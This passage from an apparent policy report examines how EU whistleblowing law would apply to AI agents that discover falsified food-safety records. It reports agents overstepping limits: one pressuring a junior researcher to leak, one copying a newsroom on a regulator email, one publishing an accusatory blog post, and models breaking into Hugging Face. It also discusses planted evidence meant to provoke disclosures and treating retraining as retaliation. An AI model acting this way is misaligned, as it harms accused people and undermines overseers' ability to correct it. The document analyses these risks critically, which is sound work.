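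A stored case record solves part of this. It should contain the two sets of figures, the file versions, the task, the checks the agent made and the files it could not open. The compliance office can then match new reports to old ones. A new session can also repeat the checks, though its answers will come from a fresh analysis, not from memory of the original session.

What a case record emphasises or leaves out will influence whoever reads it, including another agent. In the simulated AI company, the researchers started the agent with a summary they had written of its supposed past. In that summary, earlier internal complaints had turned out to matter and leadership had praised the process. This history may have affected how the agent judged the next problem. A case record should therefore separate evidence from interpretation and leave out speeches about the importance of the cause.

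Slavkovik and colleagues would record the reporting agent under a pseudonym and keep its real identity in a protected vault, where only designated investigators could look it up and the system would log each access. The agent has little need of this protection, but its user may need it badly. A description such as "the agent that compiled the quarter's contamination tests" identifies the employee who asked for the tests, and colleagues may assume that employee made the complaint.

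Another remedy would be to give the agent lasting memory and let it check for a reply. This is technically easy enough, since the European Commission noted in 2021 that existing technology already allowed two-way contact with anonymous reporters, and an agent could collect messages the same way. But the agent would also have to judge whether the reply was adequate, usually without seeing the interviews or paper files behind it. It would carry an accusation from one task to the next, perhaps for months, and could come to interpret every later oddity as part of a cover-up.

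A named human is better placed than the agent to take over the case, answer questions, receive the feedback and decide whether to escalate the matter. Unlike the agent, this person could have the Directive's protection if they escalated it. They should not also be the investigator, who would then be reporting to themselves. The user could take on the role if they are not a suspect, and otherwise an internal auditor or an employee representative could.

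The deployer should appoint the case owner before anything goes wrong. When the agent in the simulated AI company could not reach anyone outside, it chose a frightened junior researcher from its remaining "human allies". It gave her evidence and helped her write a post to researchers at other companies. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it was hard to hold her fully responsible, because much of her motivation had come from the AI. A case owner appointed in advance knows what the role involves and can refuse it, and an agent that hands over the record only once has little opportunity to pressure them.

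The case owner may still do nothing. Scheduled alerts can guard against that better than relying on an agent to remember to follow up. The reporting system could alert the second recipient if nobody has acknowledged the report after seven days, or much sooner if it concerns food that is about to leave the warehouse, and again if the feedback is late. If both people ignore the alerts, the internal route has failed, and the system will have a record of when each of them received the report.

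## Reporting to a competent authority

If nobody inside the food company deals with the altered figures, a human clerk can report them to a public authority, and could have done so on the first day. The authority's staff may never have seen the company's laboratory, but they can act against the people who run the company, which a compliance office usually cannot do.

### What the authority has to do

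Under Article 11, member states must give their competent authorities adequate resources. These authorities can be regulators, police forces, anti-corruption bodies or ombudsmen (recital 64). Each authority must run a confidential channel for written and oral reports, with trained staff to handle them. The authority's website must give the contact details and explain the procedure. If a report arrives somewhere else, such as the general enquiries address, whoever opens it must forward it unchanged to the trained staff and must not reveal who sent it or whom it accuses.

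The deadlines are close to those for companies. The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six if it can justify the delay. At that point, the authority may say only that an investigation has started. It must tell the whistleblower the final outcome later, under national procedures.

The authority can skip the acknowledgment if the reporting person asks it to, or if it reasonably believes that a reply would put their confidentiality at risk. This exception would matter for an agent that wrote from a company mailbox, because the acknowledgment would go back to that mailbox, where the person who changed the figures might read it.

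States may let authorities close a case if the breach is clearly minor, or if the report repeats an old one and contains no meaningful new information. The authority must still give the reporting person its reasons. States may also let authorities deal with serious reports first when many come in. Recital 70 mentions reports of documentation breaches as a burden that states may want to relieve. A clerk who writes only that "the register does not match the laboratory files" could therefore make contaminated food sound like a filing error. The report should start by saying that the original figures are over the legal limit.

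These powers would do little to help an authority handle a large number of mistaken reports from agents. An authority can close a repetitive report only if it has already concluded the procedure on the earlier one, so if thirty messages about the same spreadsheet arrived in one week, it would have to assess them all. A false alarm about contaminated food doesn't look minor, and would probably go to the front of the queue. In the invented example with 1,090 flags, about 1,000 were false. If one inspector needed half a day to check each false flag, the work would take 500 working days, or more than two years.

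### Choosing the authority

Irish law calls its competent authorities "prescribed persons". The list in the Irish Statute Book (2020) gives the office-holders and the matters each one covers. Workers who report to a prescribed person instead of their employer must make sure they choose the right one, according to the Government of Ireland's *Prescribed persons*.

If the food company were Irish, the clerk would look for the entry that covers food safety. The names of the authorities can mislead. The Health and Safety Authority, for example, covers safety at work, not food contamination.

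The recipient depends on which rule was broken, whatever the company's industry. If the altered file were a record of leaked customer data, the clerk would write to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, even though the employer makes food. A report about a breach of financial services rules would often go to the Central Bank, which the Government of Ireland's *The Minister for Public Expenditure and Reform Michael McGrath TD signs order* gives as an example of a prescribed person.

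Financial services also have their own reporting rules, for instance on market abuse. Under Article 3, those rules apply first and the Directive covers what they leave out. Some reports can go to an EU body, such as the European Securities and Markets Authority, with the same protection as a report to a national authority. The same facts can concern two authorities. If the food company's shares are publicly traded, hiding the contamination might also mislead investors.

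If someone reports a breach to an authority that lacks the power to deal with it, Article 11(6) requires that authority to pass the report securely to one that has the power, and to tell the reporting person. Ireland also has a Protected Disclosures Commissioner whose main job is forwarding reports. The Commissioner's office handled more than 950 reports in its first three years, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The office's *Information for recipients* explains that it accepts a report itself if the Commissioner cannot identify a suitable recipient.

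An agent with a browser could find the Irish list in seconds, but should not rely on what it remembers from training. The 2020 order added ten bodies to the list. The Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025) then deleted one entry and rewrote others. Deciding which rule has been broken is harder, since the agent may not know why the figures changed. If the agent chooses the wrong authority, forwarding the report corrects the mistake but also shows an unproven accusation to a second set of officials.

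### When to go straight to an authority

Recital 62 of the Whistleblowing Directive describes when reporting directly to an authority is likely to work better than reporting internally. Most of the reasons it gives concern the breach rather than the reporter, so they could in principle apply to an AI agent too.

The exception is retaliation. A clerk who expects to lose their job, or who thinks the compliance office will leak their name, has a good reason to avoid the internal channel, but the agent has no such reason. If its user has one, the user should decide whether to contact the authority, because an agent that does it for them could leave them worse off.

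An authority is also a better recipient if the person with ultimate responsibility is involved in the breach. If the managing director ordered the lower figures, perhaps nobody in the company can overrule the order. A clerk may know from meetings that the director gave the order, but an agent will often know only which account saved the file, so it has less reason to rule out every manager as a recipient.

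Someone may also destroy the evidence. An authority may have the power to seize files, while the compliance office can only secure the company's own copies. But an honest compliance office could do that within an hour of being alerted. The risk of losing evidence is therefore a strong reason to report outside the company only if the agent has some sign that the office itself is compromised.

The legislators also mention cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. An internal report could warn the participants before the authorities search their offices, but it could also give the company a chance to confess. Under the EU's leniency policy, a company that reveals its own cartel can have its fine reduced or cancelled. For an agent, the legal department is usually a safer recipient than the competition authority or a guilty sales director. The deployer might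 lose its chance at leniency if the agent wrote to the authority first, and a guilty director might destroy evidence the authority needs.

Urgency is the strongest reason to report to an authority in the food company's case. But if the batch leaves the warehouse tonight, the authority may not read the agent's email in time. It has seven days to acknowledge a report, and although it might act much sooner, the agent can't count on that. A quality director who isn't a suspect can stop the lorry with a phone call. The authority becomes the better choice if nobody at the company responds, or if the food is already in the shops.

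If another law requires a person to report, the agent does not take over that duty, but it can tell the user or the compliance office that the duty may exist. The company can then contact the authority itself, which recital 57 lists as a possible response to an internal report. The authority would hear about the contamination from people who had seen the retest records and could answer its questions.

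### Breaches of the EU AI Act

An agent may also find breaches of the rules on AI, perhaps by the company that developed it. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates companies that make and use AI. Its Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who submit them. The article creates no separate protection for AI systems that report.

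Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in the Act's current timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI changed that timetable in July 2026. It did not amend Article 87, but it postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, until December 2027 or August 2028. Someone who reports today that such a system lacks the required safeguards may therefore describe something that is not yet a breach. The bans on certain uses of AI and the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, mostly apply already.

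The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces many of these rules, has run a reporting channel since November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the intended users.

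People outside the EU can also use the tool, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. But the Directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their contract and they meet its other conditions. An engineer in California could therefore send evidence to the AI Office and have no protection under the Directive if their employer dismissed them for it.

People without such a connection can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, a separate channel open to any person or organisation. Complainants must identify themselves and give contact details. The tool covers only the AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, and it excludes complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build their own products on someone else's model can make those complaints through a third channel.

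An AI agent does not fit any of these channels. It may see a developer's work more closely than most employees do, but it is neither an individual with a professional connection nor an organisation that can file a complaint. The Commission's description of the whistleblower tool includes no policy on reports from AI agents. Because the tool accepts anonymous reports, the office might not realise that an agent had written one. If a developer allows its agents to write to an authority, those agents should have to state that an AI wrote the message and whether a human checked it.

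Even a human may find it hard to choose between the AI Office and a national authority. If one developer makes both the model and the agent built on it, the AI Office generally supervises that developer, while the food company that uses the agent normally remains under national supervision. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement"), cites a European Parliament briefing that found delays at national level. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

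The contamination figures would still go to the food safety authority, since an AI agent finding them does not make the alteration a breach of the AI Act.

Reports from an AI developer's employees may be especially valuable because outsiders see so little of the work. OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

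### What is missing when an agent reports

An authority that receives a message from an agent can still inspect the warehouse and demand the laboratory's files. For some purposes the agent may even be a better source than a clerk, since it can give exact file names and times and has no grudge against the quality director. But the Directive's procedure is designed for reports from a person who can answer questions.

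An inspector would want to know who had access to the laboratory, whether the company retests failed batches and what the director said when the results came in. A clerk may be able to answer from memory, but the agent knows only what was in its files, and its session has probably ended. The inspector could ask for the session logs, but the deployer or the developer holds them, so the request might alert the suspect. The logs would show what the agent opened and wrote, but they would not include conversations in the laboratory.

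The authority would also have no reporting person whose identity it must keep confidential. Under recital 76, it should protect the identities of colleagues named in a report too, but that may not help the employee who asked the agent to compile the tests, because the company's own records show who gave the agent the task.

If the company blames and dismisses the employee, the Directive's ban on retaliation may not apply, because the agent sent the message and the employee reported nothing. National employment law might help. The employee would have been safer reporting the figures themselves, because under Article 21 the company would have had to prove that it dismissed them on other, justified grounds.

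The Directive also leaves unclear who would answer for an agent's knowingly false report, because its penalties for such reports apply only to reporting persons. Other laws may make the deployer or developer liable for damage, but if the agent had misread a retest, it would be difficult to prove that either of them knew the report was false. An authority would therefore have reason to check an agent's report more carefully before acting on it, which would reduce the speed that made the agent attractive.

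An agent's message would probably count as an ordinary tip, so the authority's deadlines for acknowledgment and feedback might not apply. A food safety authority would still be foolish to ignore a detailed tip about contamination.

### When an employee reports the agent's findings

Most of these problems disappear if an employee reads the agent's findings and reports them. The authority can then question the employee and must protect their identity, and the employee can face a penalty for a knowingly false report.

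The employee should check the agent's summary against the original files rather than simply forward it, because a court could treat the summary as hearsay or ask why the employee relied on software when the files were easy to open. In *Gawlik*, a doctor lost his case because he had not read the paper files, so it would be wise to open the register and the laboratory's file and compare the figures, which might take ten minutes. If the agent compared 40,000 records, the employee can check a sample and explain in the report which conclusions rest on the agent's work.

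They should also leave out what the authority doesn't need, because Article 21 covers only disclosures that reasonably seem necessary to reveal the breach. Two sets of figures and the file history would probably meet that test, but an export of all the quality department's mail might not. If the employee had the agent search folders that the employee was not allowed to open, Article 21(3) still protects them from liability for obtaining the information, unless doing so was a crime in itself.

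The agent can help the employee find the right authority and set out the evidence. It can also put the employee at risk, because the employer may be able to read the conversation where they draft the report. Article 16 binds the people who handle the report, but it does not make that conversation private. The agent should warn the employee of this before helping draft the report, and suggest writing it on a device the company does not control.

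A deployer that used the agent to talk employees out of reporting could face a penalty for hindering reports. EU food law also forbids food businesses to discourage employees and others from cooperating with the authorities where their cooperation could prevent or reduce a risk from food (recital 12). If an employee asks how to contact the food safety authority, the agent should tell them.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the employee may do nothing. They may be afraid or involved in the fraud, and then the figures never reach the authority, although an agent with permission could have sent them. But an employee may also stay silent because they remember the retest. The agent usually can't tell which reason applies, and neither can an inspector who has only the agent's message.

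## Going public

An employee who takes the contamination figures to the food safety authority and gets no result can still tell the public. Customers would then hear about the food directly, but so would competitors and investors, perhaps before anyone had checked the accusation. The Directive therefore sets conditions for public disclosure that the other two routes don't have. These conditions depend on what the reporter fears and can know, and an AI agent differs from a human employee in both respects.

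### What Article 15 requires

Besides having the reasonable grounds that every route requires, anyone who goes public must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 15(1).

Point (a) covers a person who has reported to an authority, whether or not they reported internally first, if no appropriate action was taken within the time limit. An internal report alone is never enough under this point, however long the employer ignores it.

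Whether action was "appropriate" is an objective question, so a reporter's disappointment with the result does not count. Under recital 79, action is inappropriate if, for example, the authority did not properly assess or investigate the breach, or took no proper steps to remedy it. An authority that looks at the figures and closes the case as clearly minor may have acted appropriately. The Directive's definition of follow-up also includes an investigation, so a clerk who hears at the deadline that inspectors are still investigating would probably have to keep waiting.

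Point (b) requires no earlier report to anyone. Its first ground is a reasonable belief that the breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", as in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible. Recital 80 adds harm to a person's physical integrity. This wording is fairly generous, because the person needs only good reason to think there may be a danger.

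The second ground applies when the person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation, or that there is a low prospect of the breach being effectively addressed. A clerk who distrusts the compliance officer cannot go to a newspaper for that reason alone, because the authority's confidential channel may still be safe. The low prospect must come from the particular circumstances of the case, so a general belief that regulators are useless would not be enough. The Directive's examples are cases where someone may conceal or destroy evidence, or where the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer or involved in the breach.

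Under Article 15(2), Article 15 does not apply to disclosures made directly to the press in countries whose press-freedom rules specifically protect the people who make them. A worker in such a country might be able to give the figures to a newspaper on the first day and rely on national law. The Directive does not name any country with such a system. The exception covers only the press, so a worker who posts the figures on social media still has to satisfy Article 15(1).

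Under Article 21(7), a person who qualifies for protection is not liable for a necessary disclosure, even if it defames someone, breaches copyright or reveals trade secrets. If they post anonymously and their employer later identifies them, they are still protected against retaliation.

### How long a worker has to wait

Suppose a clerk at the food company reports the altered figures internally on 1 March. The company must give feedback by 8 June but does nothing. On 9 June the clerk writes to the authority, which has until 16 June to acknowledge the report.

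Article 11(2)(d) does not specify when the authority's three months for feedback start. The deadline is 9 September if they run from the report, and 16 September if they run from the last day for acknowledging it. If the authority can justify taking six months, the deadline moves to 9 or 16 December. A cautious clerk would use the later date in either case.

The clerk could instead write to the authority on 1 March. The table uses the later dates and shows the wait from 1 March to the day after the authority's deadline.

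| | Company first, then authority | Authority on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the authority | 9 June | 1 March |
| Authority's feedback due | 16 September | 8 June |
| Feedback due if extended | 16 December | 8 September |
| Wait before going public | 200 or 291 days | 100 or 192 days |

Reporting internally first therefore doubles the shorter wait. The clerk can avoid this delay by reporting to the company and the authority on the same day. Both deadlines then fall on 8 June, and the company still has a chance to correct the problem.

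Article 15 leaves it unclear which time limit must run out before someone can go public, because it refers to the company's "or" the authority's. Read literally, it would let a clerk who wrote to the company on 1 March and to the authority on 1 June go public on 9 June, when the company's time had run out but the authority had received the report only eight days earlier. Reporting to the authority would then be a formality, so a court might well reject the literal reading.

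An agent could work out these dates easily, but if it forgets the task when its session ends, someone else has to keep the record. The test in Article 15 is also whether "the person" who goes public reported first. If the agent wrote to the authority in March and the employee using it relied on that message, the employee may have to send their own report in June and start waiting again.

### How the European Court of Human Rights weighs a public disclosure

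A worker who goes public may also rely on freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights set out the main test in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. Prosecutors were investigating four police officers for ill-treating detainees, and the officers asked leading politicians for protection. The deputy speaker of parliament forwarded their letter to the Prosecutor General and asked in a note whether the Prosecutor General's deputy was "fighting crime or the police". The investigation later ended. Moldova's president publicly urged law enforcement to resist political pressure. A few days later, in January 2003, Guja sent a newspaper the note and a letter about one officer's earlier conviction. The office dismissed him in March.

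The judges started from an employee's duty of discretion, under which an employee should report first to a superior or another competent body and go public only as a last resort, when reporting to them is "clearly impracticable". They also considered the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the damage to the employer, the employee's motive and the severity of the penalty.

The judges ruled unanimously for Guja. Moldova had no procedure for reporting wrongdoing at work, and the Prosecutor General had known about the note for some six months and appeared to have given in to the pressure. The letters were genuine and Guja had no personal grievance. The judges accepted that the newspaper's story may have harmed confidence in the prosecutors, but thought it more important for the public to know. Guja won another case in February 2018, over retaliation against him, as Weber reports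 in *Court rules on retaliation against Moldavian whistleblower*.

In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights applied the test to Brigitte Heinisch, a geriatric nurse at a Berlin nursing home. From January 2003 she and her colleagues repeatedly told managers that the home had too few staff to care for patients properly. In November 2004 her lawyer gave managers about two weeks to respond, and they rejected the accusations. On 7 December he filed a criminal complaint, which prosecutors dropped within a month. The home gave her notice in January 2005, citing repeated illness. Her friends and trade union then issued a leaflet that mentioned the complaint, and the home dismissed her without notice.

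A German appeal court upheld that dismissal, finding the criminal complaint disproportionate. The European judges disagreed. They thought more internal complaints would probably have been useless, and they gave her credit for going to the prosecutors before seeking publicity. They also tolerated some exaggeration because inspectors had found real shortcomings. But they defended the complaint more than the leaflet, so the case is better evidence for reporting to an authority first than for going public afterwards.

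*Halet v. Luxembourg* arose from the LuxLeaks affair. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC, which obtained favourable tax agreements in Luxembourg for multinational companies. After a television programme based on a colleague's leak, he gave the same journalist 14 clients' tax returns and two covering letters. A Luxembourg appeal court fined him €1,000. It found that the documents contained no "essential, new and previously unknown" information and that the harm to PwC outweighed the public interest in them.

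In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Grand Chamber, the largest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, ruled for Halet by twelve votes to five. It kept the six criteria from *Guja* without ranking them. The judges explained that the preference for internal channels is not absolute, because those channels have to exist and work. PwC's tax practices were legal and part of its normal business, so Halet had no illegal conduct to ask his superiors to stop. In such a case, a worker may go straight to an outside channel and, where necessary, to the media.

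The judges also widened the harm that courts must weigh. It now includes effects on third parties, such as PwC's clients, and on the public interest in professional secrecy and in preventing theft. The case for disclosure is strongest when the conduct is unlawful, weaker when it is lawful but reprehensible, and weaker still when the information only adds to a public controversy. Whistleblowers must still check the information first, which Gawlik had failed to do.

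Four of the dissenting judges objected to the last of those categories, arguing that almost anything could fall into it, even a leader's health. They thought the judgment left potential whistleblowers and prosecutors with "difficult choices with uncertain outcomes".

That criticism is more serious if the test becomes an instruction for an agent. Judges apply it after the disclosure, with evidence from both sides, and Luxembourg's judges still reached a different answer from the majority in Strasbourg. An agent would have to apply it before disclosing anything, with one company's files and nobody to argue the other side. Article 15 is a better starting point because it lists facts to look for. It also leaves out motive, which matters in *Guja* but would be hard to establish for an agent.

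Another reason the European Court of Human Rights gave for protecting employees is that an employee may be the only person, or one of very few, who knows what is happening at work. This reason seldom applies to an agent. At the food company, the laboratory produced the original results, someone changed the register, and the user can open both files. The agent may be the first to compare them, but others can make the same comparison once it points out the difference.

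### What retaliation could mean for an AI agent

Because an agent cannot be a reporting person, nothing a company does to it can legally count as retaliation. A developer writing its own rule could still treat some actions as retaliation, such as shutting the agent down, retraining it to report less, or taking away its email. Some of these resemble the suspension and transfer of duties that Article 19 prohibits.

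If retraining, replacing or restricting an agent counts as retaliation, an agent will almost always have reason to expect it. Developers regularly retrain and replace models, and a company that found its agent writing to a regulator would probably restrict the agent's access the same day. The agent could then conclude that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation and that it may therefore go straight to a newspaper, so the condition would no longer restrict public disclosure.

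The rule could define retaliation more narrowly, as unjustified retraining prompted by a report, which is closer to the Directive but doesn't help much. Whether retraining is justified depends largely on whether the report was right, and nobody knows that yet when the agent is choosing a recipient. If the agent mistook an ordinary retest for fraud, for example, the developer should retrain it because of that report. And if developers had the same burden of proof as employers, they would have to defend every correction they made after a mistaken report.

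If retraining and shutdown don't count as retaliation, no agent can ever meet the condition. Little is lost, because the condition matters for people who would otherwise tell nobody for fear of losing their jobs. A developer can instruct an agent to report internally, so the agent does not need a newspaper as a safer alternative. Someone who thinks retraining can harm an AI system has a reason to want limits on retraining, but publishing a food company's records would not create those limits. A rule that treated correction as an injury could also give agents a reason to resist correction, which would make their mistakes harder to fix.

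A rule for agents can leave out the retaliation condition. The agent's user could still suffer retaliation, but that is a reason to let the user decide whether to go public, as with a report to an authority.

### Danger and collusion

The other grounds for going straight to the public depend on what the reporter has reason to believe, so planted evidence is a particular problem for an agent. Anyone can read Article 15, so a person who wanted to provoke a disclosure would know what to plant. They could forge a delivery note showing that the batch leaves by lorry tonight, an email ordering staff to delete the laboratory's records, and another hinting that the inspector is the director's friend.

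The rewards for planting evidence are also larger on this route. A competitor gains little if the agent sends a false report to the compliance office, where someone can telephone the laboratory. The competitor, or an investor who has bet on a fall in the share price, gains much more if the company's own agent publicly announces that the food is contaminated. Readers cannot open the laboratory's files, and some will never see the correction.

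Collusion is especially hard for an agent to judge. A clerk may have noticed that the company always knows about surprise inspections a day ahead, while an agent's only evidence may be one sentence in an email. If the agent believes that sentence, it won't report to the authority best able to disprove it. It should be suspicious of a document that discredits everyone who could check the story. Real corruption can look the same, as it did to Guja, but he worked in the prosecutors' office and could see how it had responded to the note.

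An agent may also publish a bad accusation when no one has planted evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* concerns a coding agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. In February 2026 the agent asked to change the code of matplotlib, a plotting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent researched Shambaugh online and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. "It framed things in the language of oppression and justice," Shambaugh wrote.

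In a follow-up on his site, The Shamblog, titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that a reporter covering the story for the news site Ars Technica had used AI to fabricate quotes. Ars Technica retracted the article.

This was not workplace whistleblowing, and the person running the agent may have influenced its behaviour. One case also shows little about how often agents do this. But the agent treated a routine refusal as an injustice that the public should know about, and Shambaugh had to defend himself in public. If the agent had complained internally to the project's other maintainers instead, the matter would probably have ended with them.

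An agent can go public by copying a newsroom in on an email to a regulator, as a model did in one test. A rule that only forbids posting online would not cover this.

### Dropping conditions or leaving publication to people

A developer could drop the conditions that work badly for agents (retaliation, danger and collusion), but that would leave little of Article 15 except the first path, where an authority has had a report for months and has not acted. The agent can check the date, but it usually can't tell whether the authority responded appropriately, because inspectors may have visited the warehouse without leaving any trace in the company's files. By then the company or the authority has also had months to look at the figures, so the agent has less reason to decide alone.

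Dropping every condition and requiring only high confidence would be worse. In the hypothetical example of 1,000,000 tasks, 50 wrong flags passed a fairly good internal review, and each would become a false public accusation. A short conversation in the laboratory could have resolved many of them.

The simpler rule is that an agent never goes public on its own initiative. If an employee reads the figures, decides to give them to a newspaper and asks the agent to send the email, the employee is making the disclosure and can qualify for protection. A standing instruction to publish any wrongdoing the agent finds is different, because protection under Article 6 depends on what the person had reason to believe at the time, and a manager who has never seen the figures has no belief about them. The rule should therefore require a person to look at the evidence and approve each disclosure.

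The agent can still help that person by calculating the deadlines, explaining which of the conditions the documents support, and removing the names of laboratory staff who are not relevant to the story. It should not press the person to publish, and it should warn them that they lose the Directive's confidentiality protection if they deliberately reveal their identity in the disclosure (recital 82).

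Under this rule, the public may never hear of a breach if everyone who knows about it is guilty or afraid. In a company that agents run with almost no staff, there may be no employee to make the decision, and the agent could be the only witness. Even then, if a rule lets the agent report to anyone outside the company, an authority is a better choice than the public, because it can inspect the warehouse before accusing anyone and shops are more likely to act on its warning than on an anonymous post. In some cases the authority is corrupt too, but an agent is poorly placed to recognise these cases, and they are the easiest to fake.

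### Food leaving today and records from years ago

Suppose the agent finds that a batch with altered results is leaving the warehouse this afternoon. Under the Directive, a human clerk might well be able to go public without reporting to anyone first. If the original results suggest that the food could make people ill, the clerk has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger. A result slightly above a legal limit might not be enough, because a product can break a rule without being dangerous.

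Even if publication is protected, it is a slower way to stop the lorry than a phone call from the quality director, because someone has to see the post, believe it and reach the driver or the shop. The agent should immediately alert the people it is allowed to contact, starting with those who can stop the delivery and are not suspects. Its message should start with the danger and give the batch number, both sets of figures and the departure time. A person who receives it can call the authority or, if they think it necessary, warn the public.

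If nobody answers an alert, the ban on publishing could lead to deaths. A developer that adopts the ban has to accept that risk, but can reduce it by requiring companies that handle food to have someone on call for these alerts. Allowing the agent to publish would help in a real emergency if people saw the warning in time, but it would also let anyone who can forge a delivery note start a food scare.

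Now suppose that the altered results are four years old and the food is long gone. The Directive still covers the breach, but the clerk would struggle to show an imminent danger. Unless there is a specific reason to distrust the authority, the clerk has to report to it and wait at least 100 days, on the cautious count. The company will soon delete its old records, but that would probably not justify going public, because the compliance office or the authority may be able to preserve them in time.

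The public may still have a strong interest in the old records. The European Court of Human Rights puts unlawful conduct in the category that most favours disclosure, and a history of falsified tests matters to anyone who buys from the company. But there is time for a person to check the paper files, ask the laboratory and decide whether to publish. More urgently, the agent should find out whether the practice has continued. If its task gives it access to this month's results, it should compare them as well, because the person who altered the old figures may still be approving deliveries.

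## How the three routes have worked for people

A clerk who finds altered contamination figures depends for protection on the law of the country where they work, and many national laws depart from the Directive. In some member states, a clerk who writes to the food safety authority before telling the company could lose protection that the Directive guarantees. Even where national law follows the Directive, a clerk who is dismissed may struggle to get the job back.

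### Late laws and fines

Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had adopted complete laws and notified the European Commission of them by the December 2021 deadline, according to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024). Eight states followed in 2022 and 13 in 2023. Estonia and Poland finished last, in 2024, according to the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and civil society groups. These dates partly reflect when states notified their laws rather than when they passed them. Denmark passed its law in June 2021, but the Commission lists it among the states that notified complete measures in 2022.

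The Commission opened proceedings against 24 states in January 2022. In March 2023 it took Czechia, Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg and Poland to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for financial penalties. The court ruled against Poland in April 2024 and fined the other five on 6 March 2025 (Meijer, 2025, *EU Court Fines Five Countries for Lacking Whistleblower Protection*).

The court imposed those fines because the laws were late. By April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action against states whose laws were in force but did not meet the directive's requirements, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have amended their laws anyway, several of them because of the Commission's comments or because EU recovery money depended on it (Nowers, *Six Years, Three Reports,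 One Verdict*, 2026).

### How national laws narrowed the routes

The Commission's July 2024 report compares the text of national laws with the Directive. It does not cover how the laws work in practice because most were too new, and it seldom names the states at fault.

The faults affect all three routes. Several states require people to report internally first, or let them go directly to an authority only in specific circumstances. Several omit some of the situations in which a person may go straight to the public. Most have made mistakes in the rules for internal channels, such as those on the deadline for acknowledging a report or the duty to follow it up.

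Some national laws have other faults. Several do not mention reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal a breach or breaches that are very likely to happen. A few seem to take the person's motives into account. One state rules out follow-up by the authorities when a breach is more than two years old, so a clerk there who reported four-year-old falsified tests might get no investigation.

*Raising the Floor*, published in April 2026, does name individual states. The Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that represents whistleblowers, prepared it with the Whistleblowing International Network, an association of similar groups. The table shows the restrictions that most directly affect the three routes, as the law stood on 31 December 2025.

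| Restriction in national law | States listed |
|---|---|
| Internal report required first, or a higher threshold for going to an authority | Austria, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Portugal, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Limits on immediate public disclosure | Cyprus, Hungary, Poland |
| More than a reasonable belief required | Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Portugal |
| Motive still relevant | France, Portugal |
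| No protection before a formal report | Austria, Belgium (public sector), Bulgaria, Latvia, Poland |

The first row mixes two kinds of law, so not all nine states in it have an internal-first rule. Ireland is probably included because of its "substantially true" test. Courts can also narrow the choice of route without a change to the statute. Germany is not in the first row, but the EU Whistleblowing Monitor reports concern about a German ruling that limits protection for external reports.

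Gawlik lost his case because he did not check the facts before reporting. But in the states listed in the last row, a clerk who does compare the files first could be dismissed while still comparing them, before protection begins. Czech case law has the same effect, according to the Government Accountability Project.

The organisation found the most widespread gap in what it calls "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their ordinary work. It lists 25 states where such reports have too little protection, usually because the law covers only people who use a formal channel. A clerk who emails a supervisor to say that two sets of figures disagree may therefore be unprotected, while a colleague who enters the same sentence in the company's reporting form is protected. The organisation thinks the Directive protects both, though this is open to dispute because Article 6 requires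 people to follow the rules for each route. Either way, an employee is safer reporting the concern through the designated channel, even if the supervisor already knows.

### Rights that are hard to enforce

The Government Accountability Project ranked the countries by scoring their laws against 20 standards, giving one point, half a point or nothing for each. A second expert reviewed each assessment. The average score was 14.2, with Cyprus and Romania highest at 18 and Germany lowest at 10. The scores measure how the laws are written, and the organisation did not try to count how many whistleblowers won their cases.

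A country's total score is a poor guide to which route is safe. Cyprus limits public disclosure but still shares first place. Ireland and Slovenia score 16.5, although both appear in the first row of the table. Germany's low score comes mainly from its rules on proof and remedies.

Those rules are weak in many countries. Fourteen states scored zero on making employers prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. In several of them, the employer can win by showing a justified reason for the dismissal, which gives it an incentive to investigate the whistleblower after the report to find one. Ten states scored zero on interim relief, such as continued salary during the case, and 15 scored zero on restoring people to their old position.

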